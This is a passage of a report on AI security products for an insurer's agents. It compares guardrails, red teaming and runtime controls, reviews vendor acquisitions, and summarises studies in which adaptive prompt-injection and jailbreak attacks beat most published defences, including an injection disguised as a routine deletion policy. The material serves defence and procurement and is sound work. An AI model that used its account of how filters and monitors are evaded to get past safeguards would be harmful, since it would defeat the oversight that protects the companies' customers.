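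DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which had no vendor sponsor, suggests that many companies have not reached even that stage. In the survey, 31% of UK businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24% of those had security practices for managing its risks.

### What each kind of product inspects

A model scanner checks a model's files before anyone loads them, mainly for code that could run on the buyer's computer. Skilled attackers can evade it, as the tests of pickle scanners showed. Most scanners reveal little about how a model behaves, and a customer that rents a model has no files to scan.

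Posture management products connect to a company's cloud accounts and other systems, list the models and agents they find, and check their settings and permissions. CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian, for example, maps a company's agents and checks them against security standards, according to *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026). Companies need such lists, since 82% of organisations in the survey that Token Security paid for had discovered agents they did not know about. But a product can only list agents in places it can reach, and correct settings do not stop an agent from following a planted instruction.

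Guardrails sit between an application and its model, or inside the gateway, and inspect the text passing through. They can block a suspicious email before it reaches the model, or a reply before it goes out. They usually have little information about the company's procedures, so they may miss a false instruction that resembles normal business.

Automated red-teaming products attack a system to find its weaknesses, usually before launch. Dreadnode's product uses more than 100 attack tactics and looks for flaws in tool servers. *AI red teaming design threat models and tools*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, explains that every such tool has a threat model built into it through the data it uses, the kinds of input it supports and the way it automates attacks. The insurer would learn almost nothing about emails that hijack an agent from a tool that only types jailbreaks into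 a chat window.

Agent observability products record what an agent read, which tools it called and what came back, so that staff can find the step where something went wrong. They depend on complete records, and by the time someone reads those records, the agent may already have sent a file it shouldn't have. Runtime control products check each tool call before it runs and block those that break a rule. Some also let staff shut an agent down. CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch, for example, stops an agent, cuts its network access and prevents it from restarting, but an administrator has to notice the problem and activate it.

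| Product | Parts of the insurer's system it can cover | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model scanner | Document classifier, open-weight base model | Backdoors in the weights; anything in the rented model |
| Posture management | Gateway, cloud accounts, permissions of agents and tool servers | Planted text; agents in accounts it cannot reach |
| Guardrail | Staff questions, customers' emails, retrieved documents, replies | False instructions that resemble ordinary business |
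| Automated red teaming | Email agent, policy assistant, tool servers | Attacks outside its built-in threat model |
| Agent observability | Email agent's steps and tool calls | What happens inside a supplier's service |
| Runtime control | Email agent's tool calls | Harmful content in a permitted action |

Vendors increasingly sell several of these functions together. Arghire reports in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* that HiddenLayer's platform covers discovery, supply-chain security, attack simulation and runtime protection. The insurer could easily pay twice for the same function, because its gateway, guardrail, observability product and runtime control product might all log the same requests. OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape For LLM and Gen AI Apps Q2 2026* (2026) lists products by the stage at which a company would use them and the threats they address.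 This helps a buyer find overlaps, but it doesn't show how well the products work.

Some of the insurer's risks fall outside all six categories. None of these products would normally detect that a corrupt claims handler had written generous assessments into the fine-tuning data. They would also miss a mail tool server that adds a hidden recipient after the last check, or a theft from a supplier's own computers. In the redesigned email agent, ordinary software already chooses the customer file and the recipient, so a runtime control product would have little left to block.

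### How a guardrail decides

Guardrails differ in detail, but many follow roughly these steps:

1. The application sends the guardrail a piece of text, such as a customer's email, before giving it to the model.
2. Fixed rules search the text for known patterns, such as card numbers or phrases from old attacks.
3. A classifier, often a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks, gives the text a score for how likely it is to be an attack.
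4. The software compares the score with a threshold and allows the text, blocks it or sends it to a person.
5. When the model answers, the guardrail may check the answer in the same way.

The customer can usually adjust the threshold. Lowering it catches more attacks but also blocks more genuine messages, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

The model's own training can also make a guardrail look better than it is. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, compared guardrails and found that output filters raised few false alarms. It attributed this largely to the models' training to avoid disallowed content. When a model did produce something harmful, the output filters sometimes let it through. A buyer therefore needs to know how the model performs without the guardrail.

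### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Vendors and researchers have usually tested defences on a fixed set of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Its attacks all work by repetition. The attacker proposes some text, scores how close it came to succeeding, keeps the best versions and uses them to write the next ones. The researchers did this in four ways:

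- **Gradient attacks** use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help. They require access to the weights, and the researchers found them unreliable.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains another language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they work.
- **Search attacks** use a language model to produce many variations of the best attempts so far, without changing any weights.
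- **Human red teaming** relied on more than 500 participants in an online competition.

The researchers chose whichever attack they expected to work best against each defence. Some defences target jailbreaks and others target prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted text from outside text | Over 95% |
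| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt that software has optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist injections | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filters text with a classifier | Over 90% |
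| PromptGuard | Filters text with a classifier | Over 90% |
| Model Armor | Filters text; a commercial Google product | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 95% (76% if the attacker did not know the defence) |

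The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching allowed as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the office-task benchmark, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. One reason is that many of the adaptive attacks did not look like attacks. An injection that got past Protect AI's filter presented deleting a file as a routine record-keeping policy. A filter that blocked all such text would also block a lot of ordinary office mail.

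Human attackers did best. Together they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, since hundreds of people could try each scenario and only one had to succeed.

These percentages do not measure the insurer's own risk. The researchers assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, and their search for attacks on the filters used the filter's confidence score after each attempt. An outsider emailing the insurer would not see that score, but could buy the same product and practise on it. The researchers also used different benchmarks for different defences, so PIGuard's 71% does not prove that it is the best filter. Models have since become much harder to hijack, so fewer attacks would probably succeed against a current model behind the same filters.

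The study is still strong evidence against relying on a low attack success rate from a fixed test. It did not cover containment designs such as CaMeL.

### Whether filters still raise an attacker's cost

Security teams can reasonably reply to these results that a filter experts can bypass still stops most attackers, because few attackers are experts. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, writing that filters are easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. However, combining several filters did not stop the researchers' own attacks.

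*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested how much two layers of defense protect a small open-weight model. The first layer marked the user's message as data and added a safety reminder. The second had the model reread its own answer, in a separate context without the attacker's text, and replace it with a refusal if it seemed harmful. The attacker was another small language model, which had up to ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

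| Defence | Success on fixed attacks | Success within ten adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Safety reminder alone | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| Spotlighting alone | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Both layers | 9.7% | 45.0% |

The layers did reduce successful attacks by about 39% compared with no defence, but the reduction in the fixed test was 71%. The attacker also needed few resources. It ran alongside its target on a single consumer graphics card, and a criminal could easily automate ten attempts. Attacks often succeeded even when the model's replies were hidden from the attacker. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker that learned only that each attempt had failed still beat the layered defence on 41.

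The extra protection also led to more refusals of legitimate requests. The researchers tested 250 safe prompts written to resemble harmful ones, and the model refused 19.6% of them, up from 9.6%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 8.0% to 25.6%. Ordinary messages would probably be refused less often, because few of them resemble dangerous requests so closely.

Bayoumi and colleagues first tried to avoid this cost by applying the defence only to prompts a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on that design. The insurer should be wary of any product that saves money by inspecting only the messages a cheaper filter has flagged.

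These experiments tested jailbreaks of two small models, not injections into an agent. But safeguards also gave only partial protection in the earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer. Filters seem to reduce successful attacks by a useful amount but still leave a persistent attacker with a good chance of success.

Filters could make attacks even harder if staff noticed the failed attempts. An attacker who needs ten tries may trigger several alarms before getting through, and the insurer could block the sender. This works only if staff can tell real alarms from false ones.

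### Why a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high

Suppose a guardrail checks 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. It catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. The results would be:

- True alarms: 95% of 100 attacks, or 95.
- False alarms: 1% of 999,900 harmless requests, or 9,999.
- Share of alarms that are real: 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%.

Staff would have to read about 106 alarms to find each attack. Reading them all at two minutes each would take about 336 hours, and staff attention would probably drift, as it does with approval requests. The filter would still miss five attacks. If attackers adapted until the filter caught only 10% of attacks, staff would get the same 9,999 false alarms and only ten real ones.

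For half the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless requests. To be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was that low, a buyer would need to run roughly 31,600 harmless requests through it without a single false alarm. A vendor's test on a few hundred examples is too small to establish this.

Requiring two filters to agree before flagging a request would reduce false alarms. If both had the rates above and their errors were unrelated, they would wrongly flag about 100 of the million requests and catch about 90 of the attacks. But filters trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so the real drop in false alarms would be smaller. An attacker would also need to fool only one of the filters.

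The burden also depends on how often the guardrail runs. The insurer's agent receives 2,000 emails a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate would send about 20 genuine emails a day to staff, which is manageable. But if the guardrail made ten checks for each email, including attachments and retrieved passages, and errors were independent, about 9.6% of emails, or more than 190 a day, would trigger at least one false alarm. The insurer could check only text from outside the company, or send flagged emails to the staff who already answer unusual requests, so that a false alarm would take up a few minutes of staff time instead of causing a message to be lost.

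### Vendor claims that lack public evidence

Independent testing of these products is only beginning. In March 2026, NSS Labs (2026), a company that tests security products, stated that nobody had yet independently tested AI guardrails, and announced a programme to do so. Under its method, vendors do not get full details of the test cases in advance, which makes it harder to tune a product to the test. But F5, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft, which all sell such controls, supported its paper on guardrail testing, according to Knowles's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026). *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), a test plan from another testing company, SecureIQLab, covers inputs, outputs, retrieved documents and false alarms. Buyers can copy a published method, but it does not show which products work.

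Meanwhile, several prominent claims rest on the vendor's word:

- Fiddler's claim that its guardrail adds less than 80 milliseconds to each request comes without the message length or the load on the system.
- Dreadnode's figure of more than 100 attack tactics does not reveal how many real weaknesses the product finds.
- HiddenLayer presents its own kind of end-to-end security as the only way to prove that AI deserves trust, but no test can prove that a model has no weaknesses.
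- CrowdStrike describes what its kill switch does, but not how quickly it works or how it handles actions already under way.
- Zenity's chief executive called agents exceeding their permissions routine for nine in ten organisations. In the survey that Zenity paid for, 53% reported that this had happened.

These claims may be accurate, except the last, which goes beyond the survey. A buyer should ask for the test data and take its own measurements if the vendor refuses.

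### A procurement test for the insurer

Suppose the insurer is considering a guardrail for its email agent and its staff's policy assistant. To judge it fairly, the insurer should compare it with the controls its model provider already includes. In VentureBeat's survey, 82% of companies named controls from a model or cloud provider as their main protection for agents. The insurer should test four arrangements: no filter, the provider's controls, the new guardrail, and both together.

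The team runs a month of the insurer's old emails, about 60,000, through each arrangement. Staff only need to read the emails that a filter flags, so nobody has to label them all in advance. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this would be about 600 emails, or 20 hours of reading. The month should include messages that might confuse a filter, such as "please ignore my last email", a lawyer's list of demands, or a suspicious message that a customer has forwarded. Because the emails contain medical details, the product should run on the insurer's own computers during the trial, unless the insurer's lawyers first approve sending the emails elsewhere.

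**Attackers who adapt.** The team reuses the 20 injection scenarios it wrote for the email agent. Testers know which product they face and how it works, and they have the same number of hours to attack each arrangement. In one round they see whether the filter blocked each attempt, and in another they see only what an outside sender would see. An attack succeeds if the agent takes the harmful action, even if the guardrail raises an alarm afterwards.

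If the insurer hires an outside firm for this, it should ask to see one of the firm's earlier reports. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* warns that many buyers cannot tell firms that test a system's real behaviour from those that run a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. OWASP publishes a list of good and bad signs to look for in red teaming firms and their tools.

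**Delay and failure.** The team measures the typical delay and the slowest 1% of requests at the busiest hour. Ten consecutive 80-millisecond checks add 0.8 seconds, which hardly matters for email but might annoy someone waiting for the policy assistant. The team should also switch the guardrail off during a test to see whether the system stops or carries on without protection. The insurer should list the product as a possible target for attackers, because it needs credentials and receives customers' messages. In March, for example, attackers reached LiteLLM through a security scanner.

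Suppose attackers succeed in eight of the 20 scenarios with no filter, five with the provider's controls alone, four with the new product alone and four with both. The vendor could truthfully say that its product cut successful attacks by half. But adding it to the insurer's existing controls would stop attackers in only one more scenario, and that difference might disappear with a different group of testers. The insurer would probably do better to spend the money on narrowing the agent's permissions.

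Other kinds of product need different tests. The easiest test is to plant a known problem in a copy of the system and see whether the product finds it.

| Product | What the team plants or does | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Posture management | Starts an unregistered agent with a shared access key | The product has not listed it after a day |
| Automated red teaming | Gives the email agent a tool that can open every customer's file | The report contains only jailbreaks |
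| Agent observability | Has the agent send one invented file to a wrong address | Staff cannot trace the message that caused it |
| Runtime control | Sends forbidden tool calls straight to the product, without using the model | Any call gets through |
| Kill switch | Stops an agent halfway through a batch of emails | Queued messages still go out, or the agent's key still works |

The runtime control test follows advice in OWASP's *AI security testing*, which points out that a rule written only in a system prompt does not reliably stop an injected instruction. The guidance also recommends deciding in advance which parts of the system to test and reporting any threats left untested, so a vendor's trial report that lists only successes is incomplete.

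The insurer should write its measurements into the contract, for instance as a maximum false-alarm rate on its own email, and keep the right to repeat the tests. It should repeat them whenever the vendor updates the classifier or the provider replaces the model. A better model may make a guardrail unnecessary, and an update to the guardrail may cause it to start blocking genuine customers.

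## How large security vendors bought the AI security startups

Many of the products the insurer might test came from startups that now belong to much larger security vendors. The buyers sell firewalls, software that protects laptops, or systems that manage network traffic, and since 2024 they have been adding AI security to those products. The acquisitions affect which tools a company can still buy separately in a few years. They also mean that much of the research on attacks against AI comes from companies that sell protection against them.

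### The deals from 2024 to 2026

In an early large deal, the networking equipment maker Cisco agreed in August 2024 to buy Robust Intelligence, a startup that checked AI models for weaknesses. Other vendors followed in 2025, announcing four deals in September alone. Most of the startups bought that year sold model scanners, red-teaming tools or guardrails. In 2026 buyers turned to startups that watch or control AI agents. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Palmer, 2026) calls this shift the key trend of the year's first half.

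In the table, a disclosed price comes from one of the companies involved, a reported price comes from the press or analysts, and an estimated price is an analyst's own guess. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* supplies most of the prices for 2024 and 2025.

| Announced | Buyer | Startup | Price | Capability gained | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million (estimated) | Checking models for weaknesses | Closed |
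| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million (reported; other figures are near $500 million) | Model scanning, red teaming | Closed |
| May 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | About $105 million (reported) | Finding risks in a company's AI systems | Closed |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million (reported) | Monitoring employees' use of AI | Closed |
| September 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million (reported) | Rules for the use of AI | Closed |
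| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million (disclosed) | Guardrails | Closed |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million (reported) | Guardrails for models and agents | Closed |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million (reported) | Filtering of prompts | Closed |
| November 2025 | Zscaler | SPLX | Not disclosed | Automated red teaming | Closed |
| February 2026 | Varonis | AllTrue | $150 million (reported) | Monitoring AI behaviour | Closed |
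| February 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | Koi | $400 million (reported) | Control of agents on employees' computers | Closed |
| May 2026 | Akamai | LayerX | About $205 million (disclosed) | Control of AI use in the browser | Agreed; due to close by September 2026 |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler | $400 million (reported) | Agent observability | Agreed |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | $95 million (reported) | Automated red teaming | Agreed |
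| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | About $700 million (disclosed) | Posture management and runtime control for agents | Agreed |

Buyers often close deals soon after agreeing to them. Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Koi on April 14, 2026, eight weeks after the agreement (Palo Alto Networks, 2026). On November 2, CrowdStrike announced agreements to buy Fiddler and Dreadnode, and it expects to complete both purchases by the end of January 2027. CrowdStrike did not disclose the prices. The prices in the table come from the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing* (Otto, 2026).

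Several other deals in 2026 concerned agents. Cisco bought Astrix, and Check Point bought Cyata, to manage the identities that agents and other programs use. Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Portkey, which makes an AI gateway.

Some of the acquired startups may soon change owners again. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) lists Varonis's purchase of AllTrue in February, and later that year Proofpoint agreed to buy Varonis for $6.3 billion. CrowdStrike has agreed to buy Zscaler, which owns SPLX, so it could own two automated red-teaming products, SPLX's and Dreadnode's, and would then have a reason to merge them or drop one.

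AI security still accounts for a small share of cybersecurity deals. SecurityWeek counted more than 420 acquisitions of cybersecurity companies in 2025, and *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) lists another 37 in October 2026.

### Why published prices disagree

The two figures for Protect AI differ by 30%, and those for Zenity differ almost as much. F5 gives the price as about $700 million, while Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) reports $750 million in cash and $150 million in stock. A press report a few days before the announcement put the possible price at about $1 billion.

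These figures may describe the same deal. *F5 to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity for $700 Million* (Faisal, 2026) reports that F5's figure is on a "cash-free, debt-free basis" and excludes the shares F5 will give Zenity's employees to persuade them to stay. A cash-free price also excludes the startup's own cash, which a buyer normally pays for in addition. Zenity raised $125 million in August, so its cash could account for the extra $50 million that Globes reports, though neither company has confirmed this.

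Prices in the table are therefore only roughly comparable. A reported figure may include employees' shares that a disclosed one leaves out, so a difference of 20% or 30% between two startups is too small to read much into.

### Why vendors bought instead of building

Forrester gives several reasons why large security vendors bought AI security startups. Buying a startup brought in specialist researchers and a finished product much faster than hiring a team would have, and some startups already had large companies as customers. Vendors also did not want to be the only major company without an AI security product. That last reason is more about marketing than technology, so a high acquisition price is weak evidence that a startup's product stops attacks.

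The startups also had reasons to sell. Forrester cites pressure on customers' security budgets and countries' differing demands about where suppliers keep their data and staff. Those demands are hard for a small company to meet.

Buying a startup can save a vendor time, as it did for Palo Alto Networks, which added model scanning, red teaming and other functions to its own product about three months after acquiring Protect AI. The company completed the deal on July 22, 2025, according to RTTNews' *Palo Alto Networks Finalizes Acquisition Of Protect AI* (2025). In October it released version 2.0 of Prisma AIRS, its AI security product, and in a quarterly filing it described this release as completing the integration.

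**F5 and Zenity.** F5 sells systems that sit between a company's applications and the networks they use, where they inspect the requests that agents send and can block them. But F5's chief product officer, Kunal Anand, argues that "a perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action" (quoted in Otto, 2026, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*). The windscreen attack on the insurer's original email agent relied on a valid request of this kind.

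Zenity's software connects to the platforms that run a company's agents and records how each agent works, which tools and data it can reach, and what it is for. It can then detect actions that do not fit the agent's purpose, but it can block them only where the platform allows it, and agents often work across several platforms.

F5 plans to combine the two roughly as follows:

1. Zenity's software builds a description of what each agent normally does.
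2. An agent reads a calendar invitation that contains a hidden instruction, such as one to send out files.
3. The agent's requests pass through F5's systems, which compare them with Zenity's description.
4. F5's systems block what the instruction asked for, and the agent carries on with its ordinary work.
5. Records of the traffic go back to Zenity's models to improve their picture of normal behaviour.

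The last step involves a steady flow of data about customers' traffic, which F5 could probably arrange more easily inside one company than through a partnership.

The plan is sensible, but F5 expects to complete the purchase between January and March 2027 and has not published tests of the combined product. Software that checks whether an action fits an agent's purpose can make mistakes, and attackers can look for harmful actions that resemble normal ones. Such a product would have little to block in the insurer's redesigned email agent, but it would be more useful to a company whose employees have built hundreds of agents with no common design.

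F5 is paying a lot for Zenity, which secures AI agents. Deutscher (2026), in *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*, reports that the price is $200 million above Zenity's last valuation and that F5 expects to gain $20 million in revenue from Zenity this fiscal year. If that covers only the six to nine months after the deal closes, F5 is paying about 18 to 26 times Zenity's yearly revenue, which would be roughly $27–40 million. F5 also cut its forecast of adjusted earnings per share by 4.1%.

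F5 had bought guardrails from CalypsoAI 15 months earlier, for about a quarter of the price. Anand now calls inspecting traffic "necessary but no longer sufficient". This fits the evidence that filters miss many attacks, although F5 has an interest in persuading customers that they need both products.

### CrowdStrike's agreement to buy Zscaler

On November 23, 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in stock. The price is about ten times the combined price of all the startups in the table, but the deal merges two large vendors, and most of what they sell is unrelated to AI. CrowdStrike mainly sells software that monitors laptops, servers and cloud applications for attacks. Zscaler's products check whether a person or program may connect to a particular resource.

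CrowdStrike and Zscaler cite AI agents as one reason for their deal. CrowdStrike's software can record what an agent does on the computer where it runs, while Zscaler's can limit what the agent reaches over the network. Each product covers something the other misses, which is similar to F5's argument for buying Zenity. *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion* (Otto, 2026) also reports a simpler commercial reason, that about 8,000 of Zscaler's customers do not yet buy from CrowdStrike.

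CrowdStrike's shares fell more than 8% in premarket trading that day, according to ABC News' *Crowdstrike to acquire Zscaler in $44B deal* (2026). The companies need approval from regulators and Zscaler's shareholders, and expect to complete the deal between August 2027 and January 2028. Until then they remain separate companies, and the insurer should not choose either one's product on the assumption that the two products will be integrated.

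### Jonathan Care's forecast

Jonathan Care, an analyst at the research firm KuppingerCole, expects most kinds of AI security product to become part of larger products. In an interview for *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), Care compares the field with the early fraud detection market, which Care helped define while working at Gartner.

At first, no single department in a bank or shop was responsible for fraud, so nobody had a budget for it. Vendors sold separate tools, such as one that recognised a customer's device and another that applied fixed rules. A proper market formed when buyers realised that they had to combine the results of these tools and decide whether to allow each payment while it was being made. Care expects agent security to develop in the same way.

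| Kind of product | What Care expects |
|---|---|
| Model scanning | Becomes a feature of cloud security, data security or software development tools |
| AI bills of materials | The same |
| Posture management for AI | Mostly the same |
| Stand-alone detection of prompt injection | Becomes part of gateways and model providers' own guardrails |
| Runtime decisions about what an agent may do, and for whom | Survives as a product |

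The comparison with fraud is useful, but vendors of runtime control will find it harder to learn from their mistakes or to prove to buyers that their decisions are good. When a payment turns out to be fraudulent, the customer usually complains, so the fraud software vendor learns which decisions were wrong and can improve its product. If the insurer's agent gives a customer false advice about cover, it may be years before anyone notices.

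Part of the forecast had already come true when Care made it in October 2026, because large vendors had bought Lakera, Pangea, CalypsoAI and Prompt Security, which all filtered or monitored prompts. The harder prediction is that runtime control will remain a product, and F5's agreement to buy Zenity five weeks later is mixed evidence for it. The $700 million price is the highest in the table, so at least one buyer clearly values runtime control. But F5 intends to build Zenity's technology into its own products. Customers may still be able to buy runtime control in 2028, though perhaps not from a company that sells nothing else.

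### Startups that are still independent

HiddenLayer, which remains independent, looks at first like a counterexample. It is best known for checking models for tampering, which Care expects to become a feature, but HiddenLayer (2026) announced on September 2 that it had raised $100 million from investors including Microsoft's venture fund. Arghire puts its total funding at more than $155 million.

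But HiddenLayer now sells much more than a scanner, and it plans to spend part of the new money on protecting agents while they run. This is consistent with Care's forecast, since a company that thought it could survive on scanning alone would have less reason to add other products. SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026) reports that the company's platform gained more than 50 new customers in a year and that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, rose more than tenfold. Without the starting figure, the current revenue can't be calculated.

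Noma Security, another startup that sells protection for agents, raised $100 million in 2025. Enterprise Security Tech's *Noma Security Raises $100M to Tackle the Next Frontier of AI Risk* (2025) reports that the company's recurring revenue grew by more than 1,300%, again without giving the starting figure.

A large funding round is weak evidence that a startup will stay independent. When Zenity (2026) announced its $125 million round in August, it said the money would speed up its global expansion. Four months later it agreed to sell itself to F5. A recent round suggests that a startup can pay its staff for a while, but the insurer should still plan for a change of owner.

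New companies also keep replacing the ones that large vendors buy. Care cites a count of 62 early funding rounds for security startups in the third quarter of 2026, worth $1.16 billion in total and nearly $19 million each on average. There were fewer rounds than in the previous quarter, but they raised more money in total. These figures cover all of cybersecurity, including some startups that have nothing to do with AI, but they make it unlikely that a handful of large vendors will soon be the only suppliers.

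### Purchases by model providers

Model providers have started buying security companies as well. OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, including by attacking them. Anthropic has acquired Opaque, whose technology uses a computer's hardware to protect sensitive data while AI systems work on it (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). Opaque said in February that investors had valued it at about $300 million (OPAQUE, 2026), but that was eight months before the sale, so the figure is a poor guide to what Anthropic paid.

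The Promptfoo deal supports Care's view that some security functions will move to the model providers. It also creates a conflict of interest, because a company that sells models would own a tool that customers use to look for faults in them. The tool may be as good as before, but somebody other than the insurer's model provider should design at least some of the insurer's injection tests.

The Opaque deal fits the forecast less well. Protecting data inside the hardware addresses concerns about who can see a customer's data while a model processes it, which is a different job from filtering or making runtime decisions about an agent. Providers seem to be buying whatever makes large companies more willing to send them sensitive data, which goes beyond taking over the work of guardrail vendors.

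Neither purchase gives a provider what F5 wants from Zenity. A provider sees the text that goes into and out of its own model, but it may know nothing about the insurer's other models or the rules for opening a customer's file. The market probably still has room for an independent product that covers agents from several providers.

### What market-size figures are worth

Vendors often justify these purchases with estimates of a huge market. ABC News reports that buying Zscaler would expand CrowdStrike's market by more than $185 billion by 2029. Such a figure normally describes an addressable market, the total that all possible customers could spend on the kinds of products the company sells. The $185 billion is not a sales forecast, and it covers all kinds of network security.

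The market for AI security alone is also hard to estimate because the category's boundaries are unclear. An analyst could count any firewall with an AI feature, or only products dedicated to AI security. Vendors add to the confusion by inventing categories that analysts then have to estimate separately. Palo Alto Networks, for example, said that its purchase of Koi "defines a new category of protection", which it calls agentic endpoint security.

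Actual sales are more informative and much smaller. Palo Alto Networks announced on its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that Prisma AIRS had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue within four quarters of its general release, faster than any of the company's earlier products. That is real demand, but it equals only about 1% of the company's yearly revenue. According to Eberly's *Palo Alto Networks Advances Unified Security Platform in Fiscal Q2*, the product had just over 100 customers in early 2026. The company claims more than 70,000 customers overall.

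Even recurring revenue figures need careful reading. Palo Alto Networks warns in its quarterly filing that its broader measure of recurring revenue differs from revenue under accounting rules, and that the range of products it counts tends to grow as the company makes acquisitions. In early 2026 this measure was up 33% from a year earlier, but 28% without acquisitions.

These numbers may help the insurer judge whether a supplier will keep investing in a product, but not whether the product would protect its email agent. A startup's recurring revenue in dollars and the share of its customers who renew would be better evidence of continued investment than any estimate of the market.

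### Research by companies that sell the remedy

Much of what the public knows about attacks on AI systems comes from security vendors. Aim Security found EchoLeak, Koi found the mail server that secretly copied its users' messages, and Oligo Security found the flaw that spread between inference servers. Each company sold products that addressed the kind of problem it found.

The acquisitions have concentrated this research in fewer companies. Palo Alto Networks now owns Koi and Protect AI, and its own research team, Unit 42, has published comparisons of guardrails. The study that searched GitHub for flagged models started from Protect AI's database of them, so even academic researchers depend partly on a vendor's data. If the Zenity deal closes, F5 will gain more than 30 threat researchers. Their group co-leads OWASP's list of risks for agents, and Faisal reports that it contributed the first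 attack techniques against agents to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue.

The findings can still be true. Others can often check whether a reported flaw exists, and Microsoft fixed EchoLeak after Aim reported it. Vendors also have the money and customer data to find attacks that university researchers might miss. Without the vendors' work, the public lists of threats would be much shorter.

Vendors' commercial interest matters more when they choose what to study and when they estimate how common a problem is. A vendor that sells protection for tool servers has more reason to publish the discovery of 300 malicious servers than to report that it found none in a year. Vendors' headline figures can therefore mislead. Koi's 12% rate for malicious agent skills, for example, rested almost entirely on one campaign.

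Vendors' claims about their own products deserve the most suspicion. When CrowdStrike (2025) announced the Pangea deal, it advertised protection against prompt injection with "up to 99% efficacy". According to a footnote, that figure comes from internal benchmark tests, and the announcement gives no false-alarm rate. CrowdStrike also promised the industry's first "complete" system for detecting and responding to threats against AI, but fourteen months later it agreed to buy two more startups to add observability and testing.

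When the insurer reads a vendor's report of a new attack, it can first check whether the maker of the affected software has confirmed the flaw, and then whether its own systems use that software, usually without talking to the vendor's sales staff. If the flaw is real and the insurer uses the software, an update or a narrower permission may be enough to fix it.

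## Dividing responsibility among buyer, model provider and security vendor

Often only one of the companies behind an AI system can fix a given flaw. The insurer cannot retrain its rented model, and the model provider cannot change which customer files the email agent may open. A security vendor can block only what passes through its product. The insurer should therefore settle each company's responsibilities in its contracts before anything goes wrong.

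### Who can fix what in the insurer's system

| Problem | What the model's developer can do | What the insurer can do | What a security vendor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rented model follows instructions planted in an email | Train the model to resist them | Narrow the email agent's permissions | Block emails that its filter recognises as attacks |
| The rented model has a backdoor | Search the weights and retrain the model | Switch models, or require approval for risky actions | Block a harmful tool call, if its product checks tool calls |
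| The claims model has a backdoor | Release a clean base model | Withdraw the model and fine-tune another on checked data | Scan the weights for a trigger |
| A new model version is easier to hijack | Keep the old version available | Test the new version before switching | Adjust its filter |
| A thief copies the gateway's keys | Cancel its own keys and supply usage records | Revoke every key and search the logs | Raise an alarm, if it monitors the gateway |
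| The mail tool server copies messages to a stranger | Nothing | Remove the server and block its connections | Spot the extra recipient, if the mail passes through its product |

The insurer can do something about every problem in the table, although sometimes it can only limit the harm.

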